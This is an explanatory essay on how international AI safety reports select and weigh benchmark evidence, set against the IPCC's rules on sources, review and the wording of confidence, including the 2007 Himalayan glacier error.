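# How AI safety assessments choose which benchmark evidence counts

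## What is an AI safety assessment, and why must it choose among benchmarks?

An AI safety assessment is a report for decision-makers in which appointed experts judge what is known about the abilities and dangers of AI systems. The best-known examples are the International AI Safety Report, which has had two editions, and the preliminary report that a United Nations scientific panel published in July 2026. Their authors rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI models. Far more benchmark results appear each year than any team could cite, so the authors have to choose among them, and their choices partly shape how governments understand AI.

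An AI safety assessment is similar to a literature review. A reviewer describes what researchers have found and may stop after noting that the results conflict. Assessors must also say which results they believe, and how firmly. The two kinds of work can be hard to tell apart. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (the 2026 Report) a synthesis of existing research, but they also write that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. They had to judge this themselves, because no single experiment establishes it.

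Safety assessments draw much of their evidence from two other kinds of document, system cards and leaderboards. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer chooses the tests, usually runs them, and has a commercial interest in the model. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score. Its maintainers may score models carefully, but they do not have to decide whether a two-point lead means anything outside the test.

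Writing for governments also complicates an assessment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a tension between governments, which want assessments to take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be believed.

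### Who writes them, and for whom

The International AI Safety Report began in November 2023, when the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, became its chair. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as its inspiration. The IPCC assesses climate research for governments under detailed written procedures. An interim version of the AI report came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, the 2025 Report, followed in January 2025 with 96 contributing experts. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanks the UK government for its operational support and for agreeing to the scientists' complete independence.

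More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 Report, published that February. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel, who comment on the text but do not control it. The United States had a nominee in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. The report is meant for policymakers, but the writers recommend no specific policies. Each edition came out shortly before a summit of governments, held in Paris in 2025 and in India in 2026. Because the field changes a lot in a year, the writers also issue shorter Key Updates between editions. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio presents these updates as a way to keep decision-makers current.

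The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has a firmer institutional basis. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025 to carry out a commitment in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Its mandate, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), is to document scientific consensus and disagreement while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, presented their first findings to governments in Geneva in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive report in 2027.

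The UN Panel covers more ground than the 2026 Report, which is limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. But some of the same people are involved in both. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two of its members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

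Government testing bodies, by contrast, run tests themselves. The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. These bodies work primarily for their own governments, often test models before their public release, and publish some of their findings.

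An international panel can cite only published evidence, and much of the evidence about AI models is unpublished. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited access to its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. A month later, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish the text (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the UN Panel's members.

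### From one question to a percentage

Here is an invented multiple-choice question. Which of these planets has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Neptune?

The makers of the benchmark store the question together with its answer, B. To test a model, a researcher runs a script that sends it the question, the four options and an instruction to reply with one letter. The model returns some text. A second script looks for the letter in that text, compares it with the stored answer and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. If the benchmark has $N$ questions and $s_i$ is the mark on question $i$, the score is

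$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

A model that gets 150 of 200 questions right scores 75%.

That number is hard to interpret on its own. Blind guessing among four options would score about 25%. If the 200 questions are a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 200}$, or about 3 percentage points, so a model that scores 77% may be no better. The result also depends on the researcher's choices, such as whether to accept "Jupiter" in place of "B", how many attempts the model gets, and how long it may reason before answering. Two careful laboratories can make these choices differently and publish different percentages for the same model.

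Other benchmarks don't give the model options to pick from. In a programming or hacking test, the script typically runs whatever the model produced and checks whether it worked. The final score is often calculated the same way as in a multiple-choice test.

One of three recurring weaknesses in benchmarks is saturation, where leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is close to saturated. According to the United Nations report, the best models score around 95%, up from 36% in 2023.

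Data contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, which inflates the model's score on that benchmark. A model trained on the Jupiter question and its answer can answer correctly from memory.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The Jupiter question mostly tests recall, so presenting it as a test of astronomical reasoning would be overclaiming. Bengio and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice format often lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut.

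Selection matters even among respectable tests. For their main chart of progress, Bengio and colleagues plotted scores in programming, mathematics and science. Five months later the UN Panel plotted scores on GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath (a mathematics test) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions that its makers designed to be hard for general-purpose models). The Panel left programming out of that chart. Both groups took their scores from the research organisation Epoch AI.

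The UN Panel's report gives the best scores on its three tests as roughly 95%, 88% and 45%. All three figures are correct, but an official who saw only the first would conclude that AI had nearly mastered expert science, while one who saw only the last would think it still failed more than half of the hard questions.

### Admitting, weighing, wording

Authors who turn a test result into a finding make three separate decisions: whether to admit the source, how much weight to give it relative to other evidence, and how to word the finding.

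Suppose a university team builds a new cyber benchmark of 50 programs, each with one known security flaw. A model earns a point for each program it breaks into. One model breaks into 30 and scores 60%. The team describes the work in a preprint, a paper that its authors release before, or without, peer review. The model's developer then repeats the score in a blog post. The post is grey literature, which is material that appears outside journals and peer-reviewed conferences, such as company, government and institute reports.

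*Admission.* Assessors who accept only peer-reviewed work would exclude the result, perhaps for a year or more, while those who accept preprints that explain their methods would include it. The international reports have their own source rules. The blog post adds no evidence because it only repeats the team's number. The decision would be much harder if the developer had run the test and published nothing else.

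Admitting the 60% as evidence settles very little about how much weight to give it. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. Suppose that 20 of the 50 flaws had detailed public write-ups before the developer trained the model. The model broke into 18 of those programs and 12 of the other 30, so it scored 40% on flaws it had probably not read about. Suppose also that the same model scores 15% on an older test that imitates a company network with working defences. The assessors now have three scores for what might loosely be called hacking ability. No formula can combine them, so the assessors have to decide which test most resembles the danger that governments care about.

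*Wording.* The assessors could write any of these sentences:

- One model broke into 30 of 50 test programs that had known flaws.
- AI systems can exploit known software flaws.
- AI systems can exploit most software flaws.

Readers can check the first sentence against the preprint. The second generalizes from one model to "AI systems". Because it uses the word "can", a single success is enough to make it true, but it doesn't indicate how often an attack works. The third is unsupported because it uses the word "most" to generalize from a test score to the world, and the 50 programs were not a random sample of the world's software.

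In the 2026 Report's summary of cyber risks, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. The phrase "in one competition" usefully limits the claim, but a minister who reads only that sentence doesn't learn how many vulnerabilities there were or how the organisers chose the software, and so has little idea what the 77% would mean for a hospital or a bank.

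Bengio had to make all three decisions in a hurry at the end of 2024. The 2025 Report stopped taking in evidence on 5 December. After that date but before publication, OpenAI announced early results for o3, an unreleased model. The company reported the scores itself, and there was no public information about what o3 could do outside the tests. Bengio admitted the results anyway, in a chair's note separate from the main text. He gave them a good deal of weight, and called one score a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he had until recently thought out of reach. He worded his conclusion more cautiously, writing that the results were evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". This seems a reasonable way to treat such evidence. Leaving it out would have given governments at the Paris summit an outdated account of AI, and including it in the main findings would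 have suggested that it had received more scrutiny than it had.

### The evidence dilemma

The o3 episode is a small example of what both editions call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on limited evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

The 2025 Report attributes the dilemma of whether to act before the evidence is solid to the speed and unpredictability of AI progress. Some risks grow suddenly. Students' use of general-purpose AI to cheat went from negligible to widespread within a year, so a school that waited for solid studies would have had no response in place as cheating spread. Yet a government that acts early may find its measures ineffective or unnecessary. The 2025 Report also describes partial solutions. Some companies and governments tie specific safeguards to specific new evidence of risk, and others require developers to show that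 a model is safe before releasing it.

The 2026 Report puts more emphasis on how slowly evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders don't. They also argue more strongly than before against haste, because early action may entrench measures that don't work, or do harm. The UN Panel's account is more one-sided. Its members write that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to decide, but they don't mention the risks of deciding too soon in that passage.

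Decisions about sources and phrasing matter so much because of this dilemma. Benchmark scores are among the quickest evidence to obtain, while peer review, field studies and records of real incidents take longer. A strict rule for which evidence to admit therefore pushes readers towards waiting, and a loose one towards acting, even when the assessment recommends no policy.

Bengio and colleagues cite research in which the length of software task that AI agents complete 80% of the time doubled about every seven months. Over a year, that is a factor of $2^{12/7}$, or about 3.3. The UN Panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months, and at four months the yearly factor is 8. If the trend continues, a rule that delays evidence by a year leaves policymakers with a figure that is too low by a factor of about three to eight. Quick evidence can also mislead, because a contaminated or unrepresentative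 test can overstate what AI does in practice.

Wording can influence a decision just as much. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If such tests are inconclusive, an author could also truthfully write that nobody has shown the models to help novices, which would encourage readers to wait rather than take precautions.

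A simple model shows where the assessors' job ought to stop. Let $p$ be the probability that a danger is real, $H$ the harm if it is real and the government does nothing, and $C$ the cost of a measure that would prevent it. Acting is worthwhile when $pH > C$, or $p > C/H$. If the harm would be ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%, so a report that raises a minister's estimate from 5% to 15% changes the decision. Assessors can help estimate $p$, but how to value $H$ and $C$ is largely a political question. An author who words a finding more strongly because the harm would be terrible is counting $H$ in $p$, and the minister, who can't tell that this has happened, will count it again when multiplying by $H$.

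## How does the IPCC choose its evidence and say how sure it is?

The IPCC has detailed written rules about which sources its authors may use and how they may word their confidence in a finding. It mostly asks authors to use their judgement when weighing one source against another, and to write down their reasons. Many of the current rules date from 2010 and 2011, when the IPCC was dealing with an embarrassing error about Himalayan glaciers.

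The IPCC has 195 member governments and works in cycles of about seven years. In each cycle, three Working Groups each write a long report: Working Group I on the physical science, Working Group II on impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III on cutting emissions. A report can take three to four years from the moment governments agree to it, according to *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for participants in two IPCC workshops. That is very slow by the standards of AI. If the length of software task that agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in three years.

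### From nominations to an approved summary

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected leaders of each Working Group choose among them. In Appendix A to its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) tells these leaders to aim for a range of scientific views, a mixture of newcomers and veterans, and gender balance. Each group of authors should include at least one, and normally two or more, people from developing countries. The leaders may also pick experts whom nobody nominated, and must report to governments on how far they met these aims.

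Much still depends on who is nominated. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by an organisation of the world's science academies, records complaints from developing-country scientists that their governments didn't always nominate the best people. The scientists said that some officials didn't know who those people were, and others gave more weight to politics than to qualifications.

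Each report has a literature cut-off date, after which the authors stop considering new research. The IPCC doesn't set the date in Appendix A, and mentions it only in the protocol for correcting errors. Nobody may use that protocol to add knowledge from after the cut-off, so a finding that newer research has overturned doesn't count as an error and stands until the next assessment. Before the cut-off, authors may use a paper that a journal has not yet published, as long as reviewers can access it.

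The IPCC's rules for grey literature are in an annex to Appendix A. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work, but they may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, companies and research institutions. The chapter team must check the quality and validity of each of these sources. The IPCC treats newspapers and magazines as generally invalid sources of scientific information, and it bars blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications altogether. When a source isn't publicly available, the authors must send a copy to their support staff. Reviewers can ask to see it, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case somebody alleges an error.

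Under these rules, an AI safety assessment could use a company's technical report after checking it, but not a blog post with the same numbers. This is a little arbitrary, because a document's format doesn't reliably show how carefully somebody ran the test.

A ban on grey literature would have hurt some IPCC working groups much more than others. The InterAcademy Council cites an analysis of the 14,000 references in the Third Assessment Report of 2001. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in Working Group I, 59% in Working Group II and only 36% in Working Group III, whose authors need company reports and energy statistics. Twenty years later, Working Group I relied on journals even more heavily. The *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6* counts 13,487 references in that group's part of the Sixth Assessment Report and finds that 96% of them are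 articles.

IPCC drafts go through two formal rounds of review. Experts comment on the first full draft, normally over eight weeks. The authors revise it, and then experts and governments comment on the second draft. Experts can nominate themselves as reviewers, subject to screening. Authors have to respond to every comment, and the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007 received 90,000. The IPCC publishes the comments and responses once governments have accepted the report. Two to four Review Editors per chapter check that the authors have taken the comments seriously, but the authors have the final say over the text.

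Governments then "accept" the long report as a whole and "approve" its Summary for Policymakers line by line. The scientists can refuse changes that contradict the chapters, but the approval sessions are political as well as scientific and commonly end with an all-night meeting. Sometimes the authors then make small changes to the chapters to keep them consistent with the approved summary, which IPCC staff call "trickle-back".

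### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

The Asia chapter of Working Group II's 2007 report stated that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". In the next sentence, it stated that the glaciers would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, which contradicts the first prediction. The starting figure was also wrong, because the Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres.

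Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins traced the claim through its sources for Yale Climate Connections (2010). In a 1996 paper, the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov predicted that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed his figures as a forecast about the Himalaya, with the date changed to 2035. The wording in the IPCC chapter is almost the same as the magazine's.

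An arithmetic error in a table of glacier measurements is even stronger evidence that the authors copied from the magazine. The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, which is about 23 metres a year over 121 years. The magazine's writer divided by 21 instead of 121 and got 135 metres a year, and the IPCC's table has the same figure.

The IPCC, however, cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. That report gives the correct rate for Pindari and doesn't contain the 500,000 figure. Banerjee and Collins suggest that somebody added the citation late, after a reviewer complained that the section had only one reference, but they label this as speculation.

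Several reviewers noticed problems with the section, although six experts had reviewed it in the first draft without criticising it, according to the InterAcademy Council. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied "Missed to clarify this one" and did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors answered that they had been unable to get the papers.

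Japan's government questioned how probable the melting was, and the authors added "likely" before "shrink". India's government called the conclusion in the draft summary very drastic and asked the authors to provide a reference or delete it. The authors cut and reworded the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter. Yale Climate Connections found that the authors answered eight comments on the section by saying they had revised the text, but had not changed it in five of those cases.

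The claim should never have been based on a magazine article, but a stricter rule about sources might not have helped, since the authors were already not following the existing one. Outside reviewers read the draft closely and found the contradiction, but nobody made the authors deal with it. The IPCC also had the right expertise elsewhere in the same assessment. Working Group I's report covered glaciers in detail, and one of its authors, the glaciologist Georg Kaser, says he warned the IPCC about the paragraph in 2006.

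The error became a scandal in early 2010. That March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to review the organisation's procedures. The Council found the process successful overall and the rules on grey literature adequate, but found that authors didn't always follow those rules. It recommended that Review Editors use their full authority to make authors consider comments. The editors should also write a summary of the most important issues after each review round, so that authors could concentrate on those and skip written replies to purely editorial remarks. The Council wanted clearer rules on unacceptable sources, a flag on every source that had not been peer-reviewed, and a record showing that authors had considered the full range of scientific views.

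The IPCC acted quickly. At a session in Busan, South Korea, it made decisions on grey literature, uncertainty and the correction of errors, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010). The following year, at a session in Kampala, it adopted a revised Appendix A (IPCC, 2011).

The IPCC did not adopt all of the Council's recommendations. Blogs are now explicitly excluded, but the current annex does not require authors to flag sources that lack peer review, which are listed with all the other references. Authors still have to respond to every comment, which Skea and colleagues call particularly onerous. The Council had also observed that the review could not be truly independent while the people responsible for a report chose its Review Editors, but under Appendix A the Working Group's leaders still choose them.

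### The grid and the confidence scale

The glacier paragraph also contained the phrase "the likelihood is very high", which the 2007 assessment did not define. The assessment defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, and journalists at the *Sunday Times* wrongly reported that the IPCC gave the glacier paragraph's phrase the same meaning.

A more serious fault was that the three Working Groups used different scales. Working Group I mostly used a likelihood scale. Working Group II mostly used a confidence scale that gave each level a chance of being right, with "high confidence" meaning about 8 in 10. Working Group III described only the amount of evidence and the level of agreement. The InterAcademy Council recommended that all three groups describe evidence and agreement in their summaries, and that authors use numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence.

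The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a common scheme for saying how sure a finding is. It builds on Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider's 2000 guidance for the Third Assessment Report. That guidance already required authors to state their basis for any probability.

IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion, so ten papers that analyse the same dataset should count for less than ten with separate data.

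The two ratings form a grid of nine combinations, and authors can say more about a finding in some parts of the grid than in others:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
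| **Low agreement** | Evidence and agreement terms only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

Where authors can't assign confidence or a probability, they print the two ratings themselves, for example "medium evidence, high agreement".

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises with evidence and agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues deliberately give no formula, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same combination. Authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and explain why they are presenting them.

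The new confidence levels have no odds attached, and authors and readers should not interpret them as probabilities. In the 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an eight in ten chance of being right, while in the Fifth Assessment Report it is a qualitative judgement. Readers who compare the two reports without knowing that the meaning changed will misread one of them.

### The likelihood scale

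Likelihood is a defined range of probability for an outcome. The main scale has seven terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 93% is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should use the term that conveys the most information, which here is "very likely". "About as likely as not" is a claim about probability, so authors should not use it to mean that they don't know.

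Suppose a team is assessing how summer rainfall will change in one region. If they can't tell whether it will rise or fall, they should give only the ratings for evidence and agreement, and explain what the answer depends on. If they know that it will fall but not by how much, or can give only an order of magnitude, they should assign a confidence level where possible. If they can give a range, say a fall of 5–20%, they should state how likely that range is if they can, and otherwise assign a confidence level.

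If better evidence lets the team estimate the probability of a specific outcome, such as a fall of more than 10%, it should report that likelihood. If the team has a full probability distribution, it should publish that or at least a set of percentiles. In both cases the team should have high or very high confidence in the finding, but it doesn't need to say so. When an IPCC report says "very likely" without giving a confidence level, readers are therefore supposed to assume at least high confidence.

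Leaving the confidence level unstated partly answers an objection from the InterAcademy Council, which doubted that the 2007 assessment needed two scales. One can have very high confidence that a pair of fair dice is extremely unlikely to land on two sixes, but it is simpler to say that two sixes are extremely unlikely. Both scales are useful when the evidence for a probability is weak. For example, a single untested model might give an outcome a 95% probability. If authors had little faith in the model but wrote only "extremely likely", they would hide their doubt from readers.

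Psychologists have run experiments on whether ordinary readers understand this language. The InterAcademy Council wanted the IPCC to print the numbers alongside the words. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give a numerical range or a full distribution only when there is enough information, and otherwise rely on the table of definitions.

### Showing the reasoning

After the 2007 assessment, the InterAcademy Council complained that it could not tell whose judgements the ratings reflected or how the authors had reached them. The remedy was the traceable account, a passage in the chapter where authors describe the evidence and agreement behind a key finding. They may also set out their standards of evidence, their assumptions and how they reconciled conflicting results. A critic can then object to a particular step, such as the exclusion of a study, rather than only to the conclusion.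 But Mastrandrea and colleagues prescribe no form or length for the account, so a team can meet the requirement with little detail.

The IPCC also advises its authors on how to reach a judgement. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they stay too close to the numbers in the previous report. Each author could therefore write down an estimate before the group discusses it. Authors should consider giving both sides of a probability, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as a fact, without a qualifier.

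Policymakers may care most about outcomes that are improbable and very damaging, so authors should describe those too, with numbers if they have them.

### From evidence to wording: African harvests

The scheme was meant to prevent statements like one of the most widely quoted findings of the 2007 assessment. Working Group II's Summary for Policymakers said that rain-fed harvests in some African countries could fall "by up to 50% by 2020", and assigned high confidence to the paragraph containing this sentence.

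The evidence was a small number of unpublished studies. Under the rules in force at the time, authors were supposed to use the confidence scale when there was high agreement and much evidence, so this finding should not have had a confidence level at all. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but it is hard to say what being correct would involve here, because "up to 50%" covers a fall of 3% as well as a fall of 49%. The InterAcademy Council remarks that the phrase arguably makes the conclusion certain to be true. The authors could honestly be very confident of it, but a minister who remembered only "50%" and "high confidence" would badly misunderstand what the studies had shown.

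Under the 2010 scheme, a team would first rate the evidence as limited. If the few studies agreed with one another, the rating would be "limited evidence, high agreement", and the team could add a confidence level if it thought it could defend one. High confidence would be difficult to defend with so few studies, none of them published. If the studies disagreed, the team could report only its ratings of evidence and agreement, without a confidence level.

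The wording might then become "A few unpublished studies project that yields from rain-fed agriculture could fall by as much as half in some African countries by 2020 (limited evidence, high agreement)." It should also state which climate scenario the studies assumed and which countries they covered. The likelihood scale still could not be used, because it requires a defined outcome, such as a fall of at least 25% in one country's average yield over a stated period, and enough evidence to estimate its probability.

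In 2007, Working Group I gave a probability for a suitable outcome when it wrote that losses from the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica had "very likely" (a probability above 90%) contributed to the rise in sea level between 1993 and 2003. The probability has a clear meaning because the sentence names a cause, an effect and a period. But many of Working Group II's 71 conclusions about future impacts lacked a date or a climate scenario. The InterAcademy Council argued that authors should not assign probabilities to such statements, because nobody could ever show them to be wrong.

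Working Group III estimated that by 2030 the effect of stabilising greenhouse gases on the world economy would be between a 3% loss and a small gain. The figures came from economic models with different assumptions, so the range shows how far the modellers disagreed. There's no reason to think that the true cost has a 90% chance, or any other particular chance, of falling inside it.

### A shrinking share of a growing literature

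These rules apply to studies IPCC authors have found, and the authors now cite a much smaller share of the literature than they used to. Ford, Biesbroek and colleagues report in *Recommendations for producing knowledge syntheses to inform climate change assessments* that peer-reviewed research on climate change grew by 14.7% a year between 1990 and 2023, doubling every 5.1 years. They compared the number of studies the IPCC cited in each cycle with the number of publications mentioning climate change in the Web of Science, a large index of journals. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, puts this ratio at 60% for the first assessment and around 15% for the sixth.

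The share of studies cited fell because the literature grew faster than the number of citations. The American think tank AEI quotes IPCC figures of about 1,000 publications to consider for the first assessment and more than 400,000 published during the sixth cycle alone. Applying the two percentages to those figures gives roughly 600 cited studies in the first assessment and 60,000 in the sixth. This calculation is crude because the counts come from different sources, but it suggests that citations rose about a hundredfold while the share fell by three-quarters.

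One possible reason for the fall is that authors have become more selective. Once thirty good studies have established a result, there is little reason to cite another three hundred that confirm it. Many of the uncited papers may also be weak or only loosely about the climate, since the count includes any paper that mentions climate change. Al Khourdajie accepts that the trend may partly reflect a focus on higher-quality work.

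He also sees a significant risk that IPCC authors are overlooking important findings, or giving them too little weight, because nobody can read so much. Any findings neglected this way are unlikely to be a random sample. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC’s climate science report* found that 99.95% of the references in Working Group I's latest report were in English, and that three-quarters of the cited literature had at least one author based in the United States or the United Kingdom. Part of this imbalance exists in climate research generally, so the figures don't prove that the IPCC authors missed anything, but they suggest where to look first for missing studies.

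Both explanations are probably partly true, and the falling percentage can't show how much each contributes. Researchers could investigate this by drawing a random sample of uncited papers and asking specialists whether any of them would have changed a finding or its confidence level. The IPCC publishes every review comment, but a reader who finds a study missing from the references usually can't tell whether the authors rejected it or never saw it. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council suggested that chapters could list every paper the authors had considered. Readers could then have told the difference, but with hundreds of thousands of new papers in a cycle, the lists would now be very long.

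Ford and colleagues think assessors should read fewer individual studies and concentrate on appraising systematic reviews and other syntheses. This would make the reading manageable, and a good systematic review has explicit criteria for including studies, which an IPCC chapter usually lacks. It would also leave many of the decisions about which studies to include to the people who write the reviews, who work before the IPCC's authors begin and are not bound by Appendix A.

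## What rules do the international AI reports set for their sources?

The International AI Safety Report has far fewer written rules about sources than the IPCC, and the UN Panel has published almost none. Both accept preprints and company documents, because much of the evidence about new models exists only in those forms. But they explain much less than the IPCC does about how they choose sources.

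The oldest rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures. Under the principles, some sources may lack peer review because the field moves fast, but writers must be "rigorous in citing only high-quality sources", a term the document doesn't define. They must also acknowledge the limitations of their evidence and be open about contributors' interests.

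### Six signs of a good source

Bengio supplied a definition of sorts in the introduction to the 2025 Report. His team considered evidence from before 5 December 2024. He repeats that not all of the sources had been through peer review, and lists six indicators of a high-quality source:

1. The authors make an original contribution that advances the field.
2. They cover the existing literature thoroughly and represent it accurately.
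3. They deal in good faith with possible objections.
4. They describe their methods clearly and examine their choice of methods critically.
5. They make the limitations of their methods clear.
6. The work has influenced other scientists.

These are indicators and not conditions. Bengio doesn't say how many a source must meet, or whether some matter more than others.

Benchmark papers are a hard case because they are most useful when they are new. Suppose the university team with the hypothetical 50-program hacking benchmark had posted its preprint on 14 November 2024, three weeks before the cut-off.

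An assessor could check the team's methods and its account of earlier work on the first day. A security specialist would know which older hacking tests the team should have cited. If the team had released the programs, the instructions to the model and the scoring script, the assessor could even rerun part of the test.

The team could also discuss objections and limitations, but only the ones it had thought of. Other people often find serious faults in a benchmark when they use it, such as a scoring script that accepts wrong answers. After three weeks, hardly anyone outside the team would have used it. The team could therefore honestly meet the third and fifth indicators and still publish a preprint with a fault that would change the score.

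The assessor can only partly check the originality of a 21-day-old preprint. They can find out whether anyone has built a similar test before, but they can't yet tell whether this one advances the field, because that depends on what researchers later learn from it. The preprint also can't meet the sixth indicator, because few people could read it, run experiments and publish the results in 21 days. The assessor might count downloads or social media posts instead, but these measure attention, and a famous laboratory gets plenty of it whatever the quality of its work.

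The paper would clearly meet two indicators, nominally meet two more, partly meet one and miss the last. That would probably have been enough. Epoch AI posted its FrontierMath paper about four weeks before the cut-off, and by January Bengio had plotted FrontierMath scores in his chair's note.

Influence, the sixth indicator, is an awkward criterion for benchmarks because it tends to favor old tests. A test gathers citations over several years, while models improve and its questions enter training data. By the time it is influential, it may be close to saturation.

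Another problem is that the six indicators apply to a whole document, not to the specific claim it is cited to support. A product page for Command R+, a language model from Cohere, appears near the top of the 2025 reference list. A product page doesn't discuss objections or review the literature. It is a good source for the fact that Command R+ exists, but a poor one for how well the model works. The six indicators don't distinguish between these two uses, as a usable rule would have to.

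### What changed in 2026

Bengio and colleagues describe their sources in one sentence of the 2026 Report's introduction, where they say they drew on a broad range of evidence "published before December 2025". They don't repeat the six indicators there, or the statement that some sources lack peer review. There is no such list in the other likely places, the page about the report's process and the note above the references.

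This doesn't show that the writers lowered their standards. The 2024 principle about high-quality sources may well still apply, although the UK government intended to review the principles before any further report and wrote its detailed procedures only for the two versions of the first one. But critics of the 2026 Report have no published test to apply to its sources, whereas they could object that a particular source in the 2025 Report met only two of the six indicators.

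The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the quality of evidence for whole groups of risks. It describes the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it lists modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis as the sources of evidence. This helps ministers, who are more likely to ask about a risk than about a particular source, but it doesn't explain why the report uses one benchmark and leaves out another.

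The cut-off is also slightly less strict than it sounds. The twelfth reference is a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its V3.2 model, posted in December 2025 according to the paper's identifier. The writers cite it only as an example of a language model, so no finding depends on it.

### Who reads the drafts

The 2024 procedures required the advisory panel of government nominees to meet at least twice while a report was being written and to comment on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat would try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they failed, the Chair decided, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government (2025) states that the 2025 Report followed these procedures.

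Bengio and colleagues describe two stages of review for the 2026 Report. Outside specialists first read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The acknowledgements list 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations and about 70 individuals who reviewed material informally. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

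Company reviewers of the 2026 report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the report cites documents from all five. The 2025 list of reviewers included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, but not OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the 2026 list, although the report cites several Chinese companies' models and two of its senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

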